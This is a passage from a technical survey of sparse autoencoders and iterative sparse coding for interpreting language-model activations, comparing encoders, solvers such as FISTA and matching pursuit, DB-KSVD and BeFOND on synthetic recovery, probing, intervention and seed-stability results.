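The synthetic evidence in this section therefore covers exact or nearly exact codes, during training and at test time. The unrolling experiments by Malézieux and colleagues and by Tolooshams and Ba, described earlier, are the closest synthetic tests of gradients through the code.

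### Replacing the encoder on a fixed dictionary

Replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping the dictionary frozen can show how much of the SAE's error comes from the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that this hardly improved on the SAE encoders' MCC of roughly 0.15 to 0.4. Dictionaries learned with FISTA reached an MCC of 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems.

The choice of λ does not explain this result. The solver used λ = 0.1, while the SAEs had trained with a penalty a thousand times smaller, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues repeated the test with a wide range of values. For 5,000 features, the solver reached an MCC of 0.4 with the best λ, compared with about 0.25 for the encoder and about 0.95 for a solver with the true dictionary. Rescaling the atoms did not help, because they pointed in the wrong directions.

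The TopK SAE was an exception on small problems. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true atoms. Dictionary learning that started from these atoms had an MCC of 0.87 on withheld combinations before its first update. The TopK encoder activated the right number of features, but only about half of them were correct. Its dictionary was thus much better than its codes, so a solver had many errors in the codes to correct.

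Choi and colleagues ran the same test on SAEs whose dictionaries ranged from nearly perfect to almost entirely wrong. In these runs, all features were equally common.

| SAE | Atoms | Atom similarity | MCC with SAE encoder | MCC with FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
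| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The solver removes most of the encoder's error when the atoms are good but changes almost nothing when they are wrong. This agrees with O'Neill and colleagues, who found that per-input optimization was the best method with the true dictionary but no better than the SAE encoder with a learned one.

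It also helps explain why two versions of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* disagree. The abstract of the August 2026 version attributes the failures of SAEs to the encoder and reports that per-input inference substantially improves results on withheld combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. The October 2026 revision attributes the failures to the dictionary instead. Its appendix still reports consistent gains from replacing the encoder, but they are small compared with the gap to a solver that has the true dictionary. The size of the gain depends on how good the SAE's atoms are, so neither conclusion holds for every SAE.

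Exact codes can help more during training than at test time, because during training they can change the atoms. Choi and colleagues suggest that an encoder's poor codes lead to poor dictionary updates, and their results fit this. With 12,288 atoms, using a solver at test time could not make up for the flaws in the SAE dictionaries, but ConSDL learned a nearly perfect dictionary from the same data. The refitting and the similarity penalty may also explain part of the improvement.

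Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a better solver has found better features. For the TopK SAE with 12,288 atoms, FISTA raised the share of variance explained from 40.0 to 42.3 percent, while the MCC stayed at 0.023. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of SAE explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance in synthetic data but recovered almost none of the true features, though a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the settings. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. This was an unusually hard test, because by the threshold Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured, reliable recovery of the codes would require about 200 dimensions even with the true dictionary.

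### Differences between synthetic data and activations

These experiments draw their atoms at random, so the atoms overlap little. In 768 dimensions, a typical pair has an inner product of about 0.04 in absolute value. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that one-pass recovery is guaranteed only when all pairs of atoms overlap little, while the concepts in natural data may overlap strongly. Random dictionaries may therefore make the encoder's task easier than it is in practice. They also make the solver's task easier, because lasso codes become unstable when active atoms are nearly linearly dependent. It is hard to say which method's performance would drop more on realistic atoms.

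The features in the main experiments are also mostly independent. The withheld combinations introduce some dependence, but only between one feature and the others. Real features form hierarchies, such as dogs and labradors, and the lasso objective can then be lower for the wrong atoms than for the correct ones. Experiments with independent features do not test for this problem, even when recovery is near-perfect.

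Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features, because they considered the usual synthetic tests too small and unrealistic. Its standard version has 16,384 features, though their directions are still random. They found that SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder used the noise from overlapping features to improve reconstruction without learning the true features. They suggest that more expressive encoders can easily overfit. Matching pursuit does not solve the lasso, so exact lasso codes may not have the same problem. But the result is a reason to test dictionary learning with exact codes on hierarchical data before relying on its success with independent features.

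Synthetic tests also tend to give the methods information that nobody has about a language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, the SAEs had the true number of atoms, and their target sparsity was the true number of active features. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the TopK SAEs activated 60 atoms, the true average. The data in the main experiments also contain no noise or other component that a sparse code cannot represent.

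Tuning can matter as much as the choice between an encoder and a solver. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs did poorly even with 100 features, but those of Choi and colleagues learned 3,072 atoms almost perfectly, so the low scores in the first study do not show a general limit of one-pass encoders. With 5,000 features, the ReLU SAEs in the first study activated about 120 features per input when only 10 were correct, which suggests their sparsity penalty was too weak. Solvers also need tuning, since both λ and the number of steps affect the codes.

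The true dictionary and codes are unknown for real activations, so Choi and colleagues propose training a method several times from different random starts and comparing the results. Across their synthetic experiments, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary and at 0.99 with recovery of the true codes. This relationship could fail on hierarchical data, where the objective may lead every run to the same wrong atoms.

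## Experiments on language model activations: reconstruction, probing and explanation scores

On real activations, researchers judge methods by indirect scores. Many use SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025. Valentin and colleagues used six of its scores to evaluate DB-KSVD:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
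| Sparse probing | How well a classifier detects a concept from the coefficients of a few atoms |
| Absorption | How often a narrow atom takes over from a broader one, as "labrador" does from "dog" |
| Automated interpretability | How well a short description, written by a language model, predicts where an atom activates |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few atoms removes an unwanted cue from a classifier |
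| Attribute-value entanglement | Whether changing one attribute, such as a city's country, leaves its other attributes alone |

The last two are intervention tests, which belong to the next section.

In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed give the formula for loss recovered as (H₀ − H\*)/(H₀ − H), where H is the model's normal next-token loss, H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation, and H\* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces it. A score of 1 means the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss, and 0 means it is no better than zeros. Zeros increase the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction scores close to 1. For example, with H = 2.5, H₀ = 11 and H\* = 2.7, the score is 0.976, although the loss increase of 0.2 is larger than for any of the three GPT-2 SAEs from Braun and colleagues described earlier.

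A sparse probe usually uses one or five coefficients. The one-atom probe is the stricter test because it requires a single atom that activates on the concept and little else.

### Replacing the encoder of a trained SAE

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used frozen-dictionary inference in an April 2024 progress update on LessWrong and called it inference-time optimization. Leask and colleagues describe it as a quick way to evaluate and compare SAE dictionaries. If the same solver computes the codes for two dictionaries, differences between their encoders cannot affect the result. O'Neill and colleagues list matching pursuit and gradient pursuit as suitable solvers. Both add atoms one at a time up to a limit, so their codes have no lasso shrinkage.

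Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) made the most detailed test of this idea in *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*. They argue that using one encoder for every input causes several known defects of SAEs, including atoms that never activate, atoms that activate almost everywhere, feature splitting and absorption. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and computed codes in three ways: with the SAE's own encoder, with some ISTA steps starting from the encoder's output, and with ISTA alone. All three used the same dictionary and training data, and λ was adjusted to keep the share of active atoms equal, so only the compute for inference differed.

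Sun, Wang and Hu conclude that the defects became much milder as they relied less on the encoder. These are some of the figures in Paper Notes' summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*:

| SAE | Codes | Normalized error | Dead atoms | Splitting | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia | Encoder | 1.499 | 0.307 | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| TopK, Pythia | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.134 |
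| JumpReLU, Gemma | Encoder | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| JumpReLU, Gemma | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.236 | 0.086 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Splitting here means the gain in a probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) when the probe can use two atoms instead of one.

Some of these improvements are suspiciously large. Giving the same output for every input yields a normalized error of 1, so the Pythia encoder, at 1.499, did worse than a constant. A working SAE should be far below 1. Part of the gain may come from correcting a badly scaled encoder, which a single rescaling might also have done. The fall in absorption on Gemma from 0.923 to exactly zero is also questionable, because the atoms were the same in both rows and the reconstruction error fell by less than a third. The zero may only mean that no cases qualified for scoring.

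Vafaii, Rao and colleagues review other, less favourable results from the same experiments in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. For a BatchTopK SAE, which limits active atoms across a whole batch instead of for each input, more ISTA steps improved reconstruction but hardly changed probe scores. ISTA alone worsened splitting for a TopK SAE on Gemma and increased the number of dead atoms for a ReLU SAE on Pythia.

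Paper Notes gives figures for a BatchTopK SAE that fit this pattern. Going from 5 to 50 ISTA steps cut the normalized error from 0.477 to 0.046, while absorption rose slightly, from 0.110 to 0.121. The code after five steps was therefore far from exact, so high precision does not explain the reduction in defects at that point. The comparison of the two starting points leads to the same conclusion. With the same λ and a unique code, ISTA should converge to the same code from either starting point. Where the splitting scores differed, either λ differed or at least one of the runs had not converged.

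During SAE training, the average amortization gap fell, so the encoder came closer to the exact codes for its dictionary. Over the same period, splitting and absorption got worse, which made the dictionary less useful for interpretation.

Sun, Wang and Hu also propose a compromise, LocA-SAE, that needs no solver. For each atom of a trained SAE, they collect the inputs that activate it, scale them to length 1 and average them. The average has length 1 if the inputs all point the same way and gets shorter as their directions spread out. They sort the atoms into eight groups by this length, give each group its own encoder and its own limit on active atoms, and continue training. Every atom in a one-layer encoder already has its own row of weights, so separate encoders alone add little, and most of the effect probably comes from the separate limits. LocA-SAE left no dead atoms on Gemma, but as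 Vafaii and colleagues note, it scored below an ordinary ReLU SAE on the same probes.

### How a better code can lower a probe score

A small example shows how reconstruction can improve while probing gets worse. It uses the dictionary with absorption from the section on proofs. Dogs add p and labradors also add the perpendicular c, but the dictionary's atoms are p and a = (p + c)/√2. Let λ = 0.1.

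For a labrador, the activation is p + c. A one-pass encoder with tied weights assigns coefficients of 0.9 to p and 1.31 to a. This gives a poor reconstruction of 1.83p + 0.93c, because the shared direction p is included twice. The exact code uses only a, with the same coefficient of 1.31. The residual has an inner product of 0.07 with p, below the threshold of 0.1, so p stays inactive. The reconstruction is 0.93p + 0.93c, which is much closer to the activation.

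A probe for dogs restricted to the coefficient of p works perfectly with the one-pass codes but misses every labrador with the exact ones. If a tenth of the dogs are labradors, its F1 score falls from 1 to 0.947. A probe using both atoms would still score 1, so the splitting score rises from 0 to 0.053, as in the first row of the table above. The exact solver computed the codes correctly. The higher splitting score comes from a flaw in the atoms that the one-pass encoder happened to hide.

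The exact code is better, however, for anyone who reads an active atom a as "labrador". For a dog that isn't a labrador, the one-pass encoder activates atom a with a coefficient of 0.61, while the exact code correctly leaves it at zero. Trained encoders also learn to switch off broad atoms, so the advantage of one-pass codes for the dog probe may be smaller in practice.

Explanation scores can differ from both reconstruction error and probing results. They are computed one atom at a time, so a dictionary that lacks half of a layer's features can still score well if the atoms it has are easy to describe. Missing features increase reconstruction error, but that error doesn't depend on how the atoms divide up what they reconstruct. Probing covers only the concepts included in the chosen tasks.

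### Matching pursuit with stored and trained atoms

Several studies compute codes iteratively while training the dictionary, and many of them use matching pursuit. At each step, this greedy method picks the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, adds that inner product to the atom's coefficient and subtracts the atom's contribution from the residual.

For the earlier atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the input (1, 0.5), both inner products are 1. If the method picks the first atom, the remainder is (0, 0.5), whose inner product with the second atom is 0.4. The code after two steps is therefore (1, 0.4), whereas the coefficients that rebuild the input perfectly are (0.625, 0.625). The first coefficient is too large because the method set it to the full inner product before accounting for the second atom. The lasso objective is 0.185 for this code, compared with 0.119 for the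 exact code and 0.301 for the one-pass encoder.

The remainder now has an inner product of −0.24 with the first atom and zero with the second. Leask and colleagues choose the atom whose inner product is largest in absolute value, so a third step would lower the first coefficient to 0.76 and further steps would approach the right answer, though each correction uses up a step. Costa and colleagues choose the atom with the largest signed inner product, which here is zero, so the code stays at (1, 0.4).

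ITDA combines matching pursuit with a dictionary of stored activations instead of trained atoms. Each atom is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. Leask and colleagues needed about a million tokens and 1 percent of an SAE's training time, which let them build dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Replacing activations with ITDA reconstructions damaged predictions about as much as SAE reconstructions did, or slightly more, on Pythia models, and substantially more on Gemma-2-2B. ITDA and SAEs had comparable automated interpretability scores. So a per-input solver can make up for untrained atoms on some models but not others. The comparison matches dictionary size by cropping ITDA's dictionary, but it does not match the training data. Leask and colleagues also point out that most types of SAE have no fixed number of active atoms to match.

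Costa and colleagues train the atoms as well. Their MP-SAE treats the steps of matching pursuit as layers of a network. It has no separate encoder weights, so it has about half the parameters of an ordinary SAE. Each step leaves a remainder that is perpendicular to the atom it just used and no longer than the previous remainder. On MNIST digits, with 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed better than four types of one-pass SAE at every sparsity level. With 10 active atoms, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its first steps tended to pick atoms that look like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes. Its atoms overlapped more than those of the other SAEs across the whole dictionary, but the atoms it chose for any one image overlapped less.

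The results on a language model were less encouraging. Vafaii and colleagues summarize a test by Chanin (2025), who trained MP-SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than one-pass SAEs, but did worse on sparse probing and took much longer to train. Chanin advises against them as a first choice for practical interpretability. His test is the closest thing to a language model experiment with gradients through iterative codes, although the codes are greedy and the loss is reconstruction. The dog example suggests one reason for the low probe scores. Matching pursuit picks the labrador atom first, which leaves no residual, so the dog atom never activates.

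### DB-KSVD

DB-KSVD also uses matching pursuit, but it refits each atom to what the other atoms leave unexplained in the inputs that use it, instead of training the dictionary by gradient descent. These residuals form the columns of a matrix E. The update finds the unit vector d and the coefficients c that minimize ‖E − dcᵀ‖², then replaces the atom with d and its old coefficients with c. The solution for d is the leading left singular vector of E.

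Suppose two inputs use the atom (1, 0), and their remainders are (2, 0) and (1, 1). The best coefficients for this atom are 2 and 1, which leave a total squared error of 1. Replacing the atom with (0.973, 0.230) and the coefficients with 1.95 and 1.20 reduces the error to 0.76.

This update lies between holding codes fixed and differentiating through them. It accounts for how the atom's own coefficients readjust when the atom moves, but it holds fixed the coefficients of the other atoms and the list of inputs that use the atom.

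Valentin and colleagues learned dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with 20, 40 or 80 active atoms. They ran 40 rounds on batches of 65,536 activation vectors, for a total of 2.6 million, the size of the whole dataset. Their preliminary measures did not improve with more data or more rounds. They compared the results with SAEs of the same size.

On Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat ReLU SAEs on every score except automated interpretability and one of the sparse probing settings. It was also generally competitive with the newer types of SAE, except on automated interpretability. The other dictionary size and Pythia-160M gave similar results. Stanford AI Lab's article on the method calls it competitive on all six metrics, which is a stronger claim than the paper's. On image embeddings from the vision model DINOv2-B, with 32 active atoms, DB-KSVD explained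 more variance than an SAE (0.817 against 0.794) and had about the same interpretability score (0.802 against 0.797), but its accuracy with a one-atom probe was lower (0.893 against 0.932).

The low interpretability scores on text may come from duplicate atoms. Valentin and colleagues computed each atom's largest inner product with any other atom and found a cluster of values close to 1. A classical theorem guarantees recovery of a code with k active atoms if k < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest absolute inner product between two atoms. With near-duplicates, this guarantee covers only codes with a single active atom. By our calculation from a standard bound, any dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 2,304 dimensions has a μ of at least 0.014, so the theorem can cover at most 36 active atoms, and two of the three settings use more than that. Like Candès's condition, this one is sufficient but not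 necessary, so recovery can still succeed when it fails.

To reduce the overlap, Valentin and colleagues borrowed an idea from Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a small dictionary inside a larger one. They divided the atoms into groups of increasing size and gave each group an equal share of the active atoms. They fitted the smallest group to the activations, the next group to what the smallest left unexplained, and so on. This produced fewer near-duplicates and improved interpretability and absorption, but slightly worsened loss recovered. Matryoshka SAEs show the same tradeoff, so it seems to come from the grouping and not from how the codes are computed.

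Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods reach similar scores because both are close to the best possible. But the scores could also be too coarse to distinguish better dictionaries from worse ones, or rewarding sparse reconstruction could distort both methods' results in the same way. The larger dictionaries may also have had too little data. The paper cites a lower bound on the number of samples that grows with the square of the number of atoms, so 16,384 atoms may need 16 times as much data as 4,096, but both sizes were trained on the same 2.6 million vectors.

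### Dictionaries trained with penalized codes

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether iterative codes produce features that people can understand. They trained dictionaries on GPT-2 activations with an SAE, an encoder with a hidden layer, and sparse coding with 100 inference steps per batch. They then had a language model describe the features and scored how well the descriptions predicted activation. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for both sparse coding and the SAE and 0.83 for the deeper encoder.

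The paper says that its sparse coding was poorly tuned, so the sparse coding score is weak evidence of what the method can do. The deeper encoder's result is more informative because that encoder is still amortized, so features can become much easier to explain without any per-input optimization.

The experiment also bears on an old objection to iterative solvers. According to Stanford AI Lab, Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly for scale and partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access. The concern has some merit, because a neuron in a later layer depends on a single projection of its input, just as an SAE's encoder unit does. But a model has many later layers, which together could do several rounds of computation. Explanation scores cannot settle the question, because a feature may be easy to describe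 even if the model never uses it.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained dictionaries with FISTA codes and tested them by probing, using a TopK SAE and a linear classifier on the raw activations as baselines. The raw-activation baseline is demanding because codes are computed from the activations and cannot contain more information. They can only outperform it by making a concept easier to read out.

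| Gemma-2-2B, eight probing datasets | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| FISTA dictionary | 95.79 |
| Raw activations | 95.62 |
| TopK SAE | 94.63 |

The FISTA dictionary beat the SAE on all eight datasets and made about a fifth fewer errors. If the two were equally good and the datasets were independent, one of them would win all eight only once in 128 tries. Its lead over raw activations is much less certain. It won on six of the eight datasets, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 29 percent of the time. On Pythia-70M, the FISTA dictionary was the only unsupervised method to score above the raw activations, but the margin was within the error.

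This is the best evidence on a language model that training with accurate lasso codes helps probing. But both the atoms and the codes differ from the SAE's, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The lasso codes also take far more compute, with up to 200 solver steps per input compared with a single encoder pass for the SAE. If the only goal is to detect a known concept, the raw activations do nearly as well without a dictionary.

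### Iterative inference with faster learning of rare features

The largest dictionaries with iterative codes come from BeFOND, a model by Vafaii and colleagues in which each code is the probability that a feature is present. At every step, a feature's log-odds rise with the inner product between its atom and the part of the activation that other features leave unexplained. A second term pulls the log-odds toward the value implied by the feature's usual frequency. Features with overlapping atoms therefore compete to explain the same part of the activation, as they do in ISTA.

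BeFOND's dictionary update is more unusual, because it rescales the gradient by the features' estimated frequencies and co-occurrences. With ordinary gradient descent, an isolated feature that occurs in one of 10,000 tokens gets an average gradient a thousand times smaller than one that occurs in one of ten, for the same error in its atom. Vafaii and colleagues proved that under idealized conditions, with the inferred codes held fixed, the rescaling makes all atoms learn at the same rate. In their analysis, Adam, the usual optimizer for SAEs, only reduces the ratio between the fastest and slowest atoms' rates to roughly its square root, from 1,000 to about 30 in this example.

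They trained BeFOND and several baselines on 50 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, after rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance. They also tested SAEs from Gemma Scope, which had different preprocessing and far more data. These are the results on 113 classification tasks for dictionaries of 524,000 atoms:

| Method | Training tokens | Accuracy of one-atom probes |
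|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE | 50 million | 0.774 |
| Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE | 8 billion | 0.774 |
| Iterative inference, dictionary trained with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 |

BeFOND's lead of 1.5 points over the Matryoshka SAE was several times larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.2 points for each method. BeFOND also gained more from larger dictionaries. Its accuracy rose by 1.8 points between 16,000 and 524,000 atoms, compared with about 0.6 for each of the two one-pass SAEs trained on the same data. The differences were smaller with five atoms per probe, so the one-pass SAEs may contain much of the same information, spread over several atoms. The ranking by other measures changed with dictionary size.

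The method in the last row of the table also computes each code iteratively, with 20 steps at test time compared with BeFOND's 10, but it did worse than the one-pass SAEs. Iterative inference alone therefore cannot explain BeFOND's advantage. The way BeFOND learns rare features is a plausible cause, but the two iterative methods differ in more than the dictionary update, so comparing them does not isolate the update's effect. The comparisons with one-pass SAEs are not fully controlled either. The SAEs trained on 50 million tokens had the same dictionary size and data as BeFOND, but their sparsity was tuned separately, and BeFOND used more computation per token.

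## Intervention tests and repeated training runs

Probing and explanation scores show whether people can read a concept from a dictionary's codes, but not whether the network uses it. Two other tests come closer to what researchers mean by a faithful feature. These are changing the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes as the feature's description predicts, and retraining the dictionary to see whether the same feature returns. Bricken and colleagues made the first test a criterion for a useful dictionary, saying that a feature's effects on later layers should match the description of the inputs that activate it. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue for prioritizing the second in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*.

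### The "too strong" objection

Bricken and colleagues worried that iterative methods might find features the model cannot access, because exact compressed sensing is NP-hard and so the network cannot be doing it. An SAE encoder, by contrast, resembles a layer of the model and should have similar power.

The lasso avoids NP-hardness, but a stronger form of the objection still applies, because a solver may recover information that the next layer cannot extract from the same activation.

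The three atoms from the background section, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), give an example. If the features are nonnegative and the second and third never occur together, the strength of the first is x₁ − 0.75|x₂|. The first coefficient of the exact code approaches this value as λ goes to zero. A neuron in the next layer cannot compute it, because the neuron applies its nonlinearity to a single weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. If the model had only that neuron, the solver would output a feature strength that the model never uses.

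O'Neill and colleagues reply that a transformer builds its representations through many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation, so restricting the encoder to one step is too strict. In the example, two neurons are enough to compute |x₂| as ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂). A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so it can subtract 0.75|x₂| from the first coordinate. Every later layer can then read the exact strength of the first feature from a single direction.

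This reply is weaker for layers near the output. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, in which the path from the activations they decomposed to the output is almost linear. Width is also a limit, because ISTA thresholds each coefficient separately. A layer imitating one step for 16,384 atoms would need 16,384 units, while a layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072. But a model doesn't need the whole code, and may correct only the overlaps that matter for its predictions.

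A one-pass encoder doesn't guarantee that the model uses a feature either. An SAE trained on reconstruction can find a feature that no later layer uses, and it can give the wrong value for a feature whose overlap with others the model does correct for. O'Neill and colleagues also point out that a more powerful encoder can keep the linear decoder. Each feature is then still a direction, so however one found it, one can test whether the model uses it by adding it to the activation or subtracting it. In ordinary dictionary learning, training doesn't use the model's output, so the test result is independent evidence.

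### What happens to the other coefficients

Adding a fixed multiple of a feature's atom to the activation can switch the feature on. This edit depends only on the dictionary, so replacing a trained SAE's encoder with a solver cannot change the result. Removing a feature requires subtracting its atom multiplied by its coefficient, so the result also depends on the method used to compute the code.

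Although a solver finds all the coefficients of an exact lasso code together, the others remain correct after an edit that only changes the size of an active coefficient or sets it to zero. The edit changes the activation and the reconstruction by the same vector, so the residual stays the same. The conditions for an exact code depend only on the residual and the signs of the coefficients, so they still hold.

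With the first two atoms, the input (1, 0.5) and λ = 0.1, the exact code is (0.5625, 0.5625). Subtracting the first atom's contribution leaves the activation (0.4375, 0.5), and solving again gives (0, 0.5625), with the second coefficient unchanged. The one-pass encoder with tied weights gives (0.9, 0.9) for the original input. Subtracting 0.9 times the first atom and encoding again gives (0, 0.36). The second coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.36 because it had included part of the first feature. With the elastic net, subtracting one atom's contribution leaves the other coefficients only approximately unchanged, because the squared penalty makes the optimality conditions depend on the size of each coefficient.

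Two other kinds of edit do change the rest of the code:

- If one forbids the first atom and solves again for the original activation, the second coefficient rises from 0.5625 to 0.9, because the second atom takes over the direction they share. This measures how well the dictionary can do without the atom, not what the model would do without the feature.
- If one switches on an inactive atom, the solver may describe the result differently. Suppose the activation is the third atom, (0.6, −0.8), and one adds the second, (0.6, 0.8). The sum is (1.2, 0), and the exact code now contains only the first atom, with a coefficient of 1.1. Only the model's behaviour can show whether later layers treat this activation as two features or as one.

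Errors in the dictionary also affect interventions. In the earlier example of absorption, the atoms were the "dog" direction p and a merged "labrador" atom, (p + c)/√2. The exact code for a labrador does not use p, so removing the "dog" atom changes nothing. Removing the "labrador" atom takes away 93 percent of both p and c. With the tied one-pass encoder, removing the "dog" atom takes away 90 percent of p and leaves c unchanged, as expected from the atom's description. An exact solver can therefore fail an intervention test that a cruder encoder passes with the same atoms.

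A solver can also decompose vectors that are not activations. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* applies gradient pursuit, a greedy per-input solver, to steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A solver needs only the dictionary, so it avoids the encoder's biases, which suit the activations the encoder was trained on. The solver's sparsity setting still has to suit the length of the vector.

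### Intervention scores

Two SAEBench tests measure how selective an intervention is. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the atoms most closely linked to one class, such as a profession. A dictionary scores well if this makes a classifier for that class worse but leaves classifiers for other classes no worse. RAVEL, the test of attribute-value entanglement from the previous section, averages two scores, one for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the others.

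The most direct evidence on exact codes comes from the frozen-dictionary experiments in *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that, in these experiments on Pythia-160M, targeted probe perturbation was more selective when ISTA computed the codes, whether or not ISTA started from the encoder's output. Interventions on the model's generated text also generally scored higher with ISTA.

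The dictionary was the same throughout, so the gains must come from better coefficients. But better probe selectivity doesn't resolve the "too strong" objection, because it is measured by applying a separate classifier to the edited activation. The results on generated text are more relevant, since they depend on the model's own later layers. As with the reconstruction scores, part of the gain could come from correcting the encoder's poor scaling.

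For dictionaries trained with iterative codes, the largest reported gain is BeFOND's. These are its RAVEL scores on Gemma-2-2B with 524,000 atoms:

| Method | Codes | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | Iterative | 0.827 |
| Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE | One pass | 0.756 |
| BatchTopK SAE | One pass | 0.748 |
| Iterative inference, dictionary trained with Adam | Iterative | 0.685 |

BeFOND did better than the BatchTopK SAE at changing the target attribute (0.800 against 0.719) and at preserving the others (0.854 against 0.776). Even with 16,000 atoms it scored 0.786, above the other methods' scores with 524,000. The model's later layers therefore respond to the features it finds, which is evidence against the "too strong" objection. But the other iterative method came last so, as with probing, iterative inference alone cannot explain BeFOND's lead. That method's score also varied most between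 training runs.

DB-KSVD, which uses a classical algorithm, gives similar results. It beat ReLU SAEs on scores including loss recovered, RAVEL and spurious correlation removal. Iterative methods would probably do worse on these tests if they mostly found features that the model cannot access. However, neither DB-KSVD nor BeFOND uses exact lasso codes, so these scores don't measure the effect of training with such codes.

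### Small changes in the activation

Stability can refer to the gradient, the code or the dictionary. An unstable gradient, discussed earlier with unrolling, disrupts training. An unstable code is very sensitive to small changes in the activation, so nearly identical activations can get different explanations. If the dictionary is unstable, each training run produces different atoms.

How much the exact code can change follows from the formula for active coefficients. If the support stays the same, a small change dx in the activation changes the code by

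dz_Λ = M⁻¹D_Λᵀdx

With λ₂ = 0, a change dx in the activation can move the code by as much as the length of dx divided by σ, the smallest singular value of D_Λ. For two atoms, 1/σ is 1.58 when their inner product is 0.6 and 10 when it is 0.99. In the second case, a change of 0.01 in the activation can move the code by 0.1.

The tied one-pass encoder has smaller factors, at most 1.26 and 1.41 for these pairs, but only because it ignores the overlap. Any method that tells two similar atoms apart has to respond strongly to small differences. The trained encoder from the background section, which nearly reproduces the exact codes for the first pair, has the same factor as the solver, 1.58, when both atoms are active.

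Exact lasso codes do have the advantage of changing continuously with the activation as long as the code is unique, even when an atom enters or leaves the support. TopK, JumpReLU and matching pursuit codes can jump. For example, both atoms have inner product 1 with the activation (1, 0.5), so a tied TopK encoder that keeps only the largest coefficient switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1) after an arbitrarily small change in the activation.

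With the elastic net, the code never changes by more than 1/(2√λ₂) times the change in the activation, whatever the dictionary. For λ₂ = 0.01, this limit is 5 times. For the atoms with inner product 0.99, that setting reduces the factor from 10 to 5, and λ₂ = 0.1 reduces it to about 0.9. The elastic net also shrinks the two coefficients further and makes them more alike, and this similarity makes it harder to tell the features apart.

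### The same data with different seeds

None of this guarantees that another training run would produce the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They matched the atoms of two SAEs one to one, once by decoder directions and once by encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

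On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 atoms and 8 billion training tokens, two SAEs shared only 42 percent of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms, they shared 30 percent. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Features that do not reappear when training is repeated can still be easy to describe. One atom responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activation with a score of 0.865. Its best match in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 and responded to fragments of words. A single run may therefore miss many interpretable features.

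Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while more atoms or more active atoms per input reduced it. ReLU SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies, including one by Braun and colleagues, found that GPT-2 SAEs shared over 90 percent of their features, but those were smaller ReLU SAEs.

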